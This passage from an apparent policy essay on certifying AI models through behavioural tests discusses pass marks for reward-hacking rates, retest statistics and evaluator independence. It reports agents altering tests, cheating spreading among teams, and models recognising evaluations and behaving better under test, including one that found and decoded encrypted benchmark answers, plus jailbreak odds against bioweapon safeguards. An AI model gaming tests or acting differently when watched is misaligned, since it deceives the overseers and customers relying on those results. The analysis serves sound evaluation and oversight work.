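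If the highest passing score were 5%, at least six of the 20 models would pass, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, would fail. This would give buyers important information that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't, because two developers with identical certificates could have models at opposite ends of the range of results.

Some results would be too close to the limit to show whether a model complies. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be above the 5% limit. If its true rate is 4.1%, testers would need roughly 1,900 independent runs to be confident that it is below 5%. Retests make a false pass more likely. In a test of 125 independent runs, a model that cheats 7% of the time has about a 22% chance of scoring 5% or less. If its developer can run the test five times and submit the best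 score, the chance rises to about 71%.

An average can also hide a serious fault. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4% and passes. If that scenario is the one most like a customer's work, the pass is worthless to that customer. A separate limit for each scenario would prevent this but require many more runs.

The pass mark also doesn't predict how often a model will cheat at work, since that depends on how often its tasks give it a reason to cheat. The payroll company's agent altered tests in 10% of its trial tasks, which were harder, but in only 1.2% of its daily changes. It would fail a 5% limit on the trial tasks and pass on the daily changes.

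Agents that behave well alone may also behave differently in a team. Even if the rate of cheating is only 5%, at least one agent in a large team will probably cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A company that runs agents in teams would therefore need to test them as a team.

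None of this covers capability misuse, which Gray Swan measures separately. An attacker has a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological weapons in a single attempt. That would meet a 5% limit, but if ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 25%. A limit on misuse should therefore reflect how many attempts a determined person could make.

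### Systems that behave better when tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency reported in a September 2015 notice of violation that the cars' software detected the official test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software then switched the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The test was easy to detect because it followed the same published sequence every time. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

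Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers online and decoded them.

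A model may recognize a test without behaving any better during it. Researchers can check by changing the cues that suggest a test, keeping the task the same, and seeing whether the behavior changes. They can also look at ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. If an agent cheats on 2% of test tasks, an evaluator who checks 500 similar tasks from real work should find about 10 cheats. Finding 40 would suggest that the test understated how often the agent cheats. Customers would have to let outsiders read their work, which many hospitals and banks would refuse to do.

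Coglianese and Lazer describe the same difficulty in food inspection. An inspector can confirm on an occasional visit that a plant has installed a refrigerator. But a plant may clean its surfaces only when an inspector is present, so inspectors may need to be there almost continuously. An AI system's behavior is more like the cleaning, because it may also differ when no one is checking.

A developer can also train a model until it does well on the test. This is harmless if the model learns not to cheat in general, but the test result is misleading if the model learns only what the test covers. Testing the model on new scenarios can show which has happened. If its cheating rate falls from 20% to 2% on the old scenarios but only to 15% on new ones, most of the improvement is specific to the old test.

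Some behaviors, such as cheating, are hard to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, however, found AI judges highly effective in unambiguous coding cases. Planted loopholes are probably more reliable than AI judges, but they reveal only the kinds of cheating that the tester anticipated.

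Testers can't wait for a real loss of control to check whether their scores predicted it, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used simulations in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, on the theory that the danger requires all three. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The same researchers designed both the scores and the simulations around the same three factors, so the correlation is weak evidence about failures outside a simulation. Such a score could help a developer decide what to investigate, but it isn't yet a sound basis for a pass mark.

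### Keeping the tests from becoming a ceremony

Behavioral tests can become as ceremonial as paperwork. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his official review in 2009. He found that the people responsible had widely assumed the plane was safe anyway. A developer that has already fixed its release date could likewise assume its model is safe and write the safety case as a formality. One protection is to pay a second team to argue that the model is unsafe and to publish both arguments.

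Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios secret, which makes it harder to train for them. But when testers run a closed model on the developer's own servers, the developer can see the scenarios and could save them, so testers need new ones for each round. Gabor and colleagues also found that secrecy did little to help catch cheating on a particular task, as adding hidden test cases to their AI judge brought only minimal improvement.

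The choice of evaluator may matter more. Coglianese and Lazer expect private certifiers to be at least slightly lenient toward the clients who pay them. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so readers have some reason for caution. Rotating evaluators would help only if the developer couldn't choose a lenient replacement.

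The best evidence on how to get honest audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used a lottery to select factories for a different system. Their auditors were randomly assigned, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much random assignment alone achieved. An AI standard could copy the whole arrangement, though far fewer people are qualified to test advanced models than to measure factory pollution.

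Incidents can then show whether the tests measure the right things. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. The site labels 43% of them as overeagerness and only 1% as tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the reports can't provide a failure rate. But if users keep reporting a behavior that no test scenario covers, testers should add a scenario for it.

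Following up on an incident also requires some power over the developer. Volkswagen admitted to using software to cheat emissions tests only after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. They had questioned the company for more than a year about its cars' emissions on the road, and it had offered other explanations. The owner of an AI standard could similarly withhold certification of a developer's next model until the developer explained why the current one behaved worse in use than in its tests.
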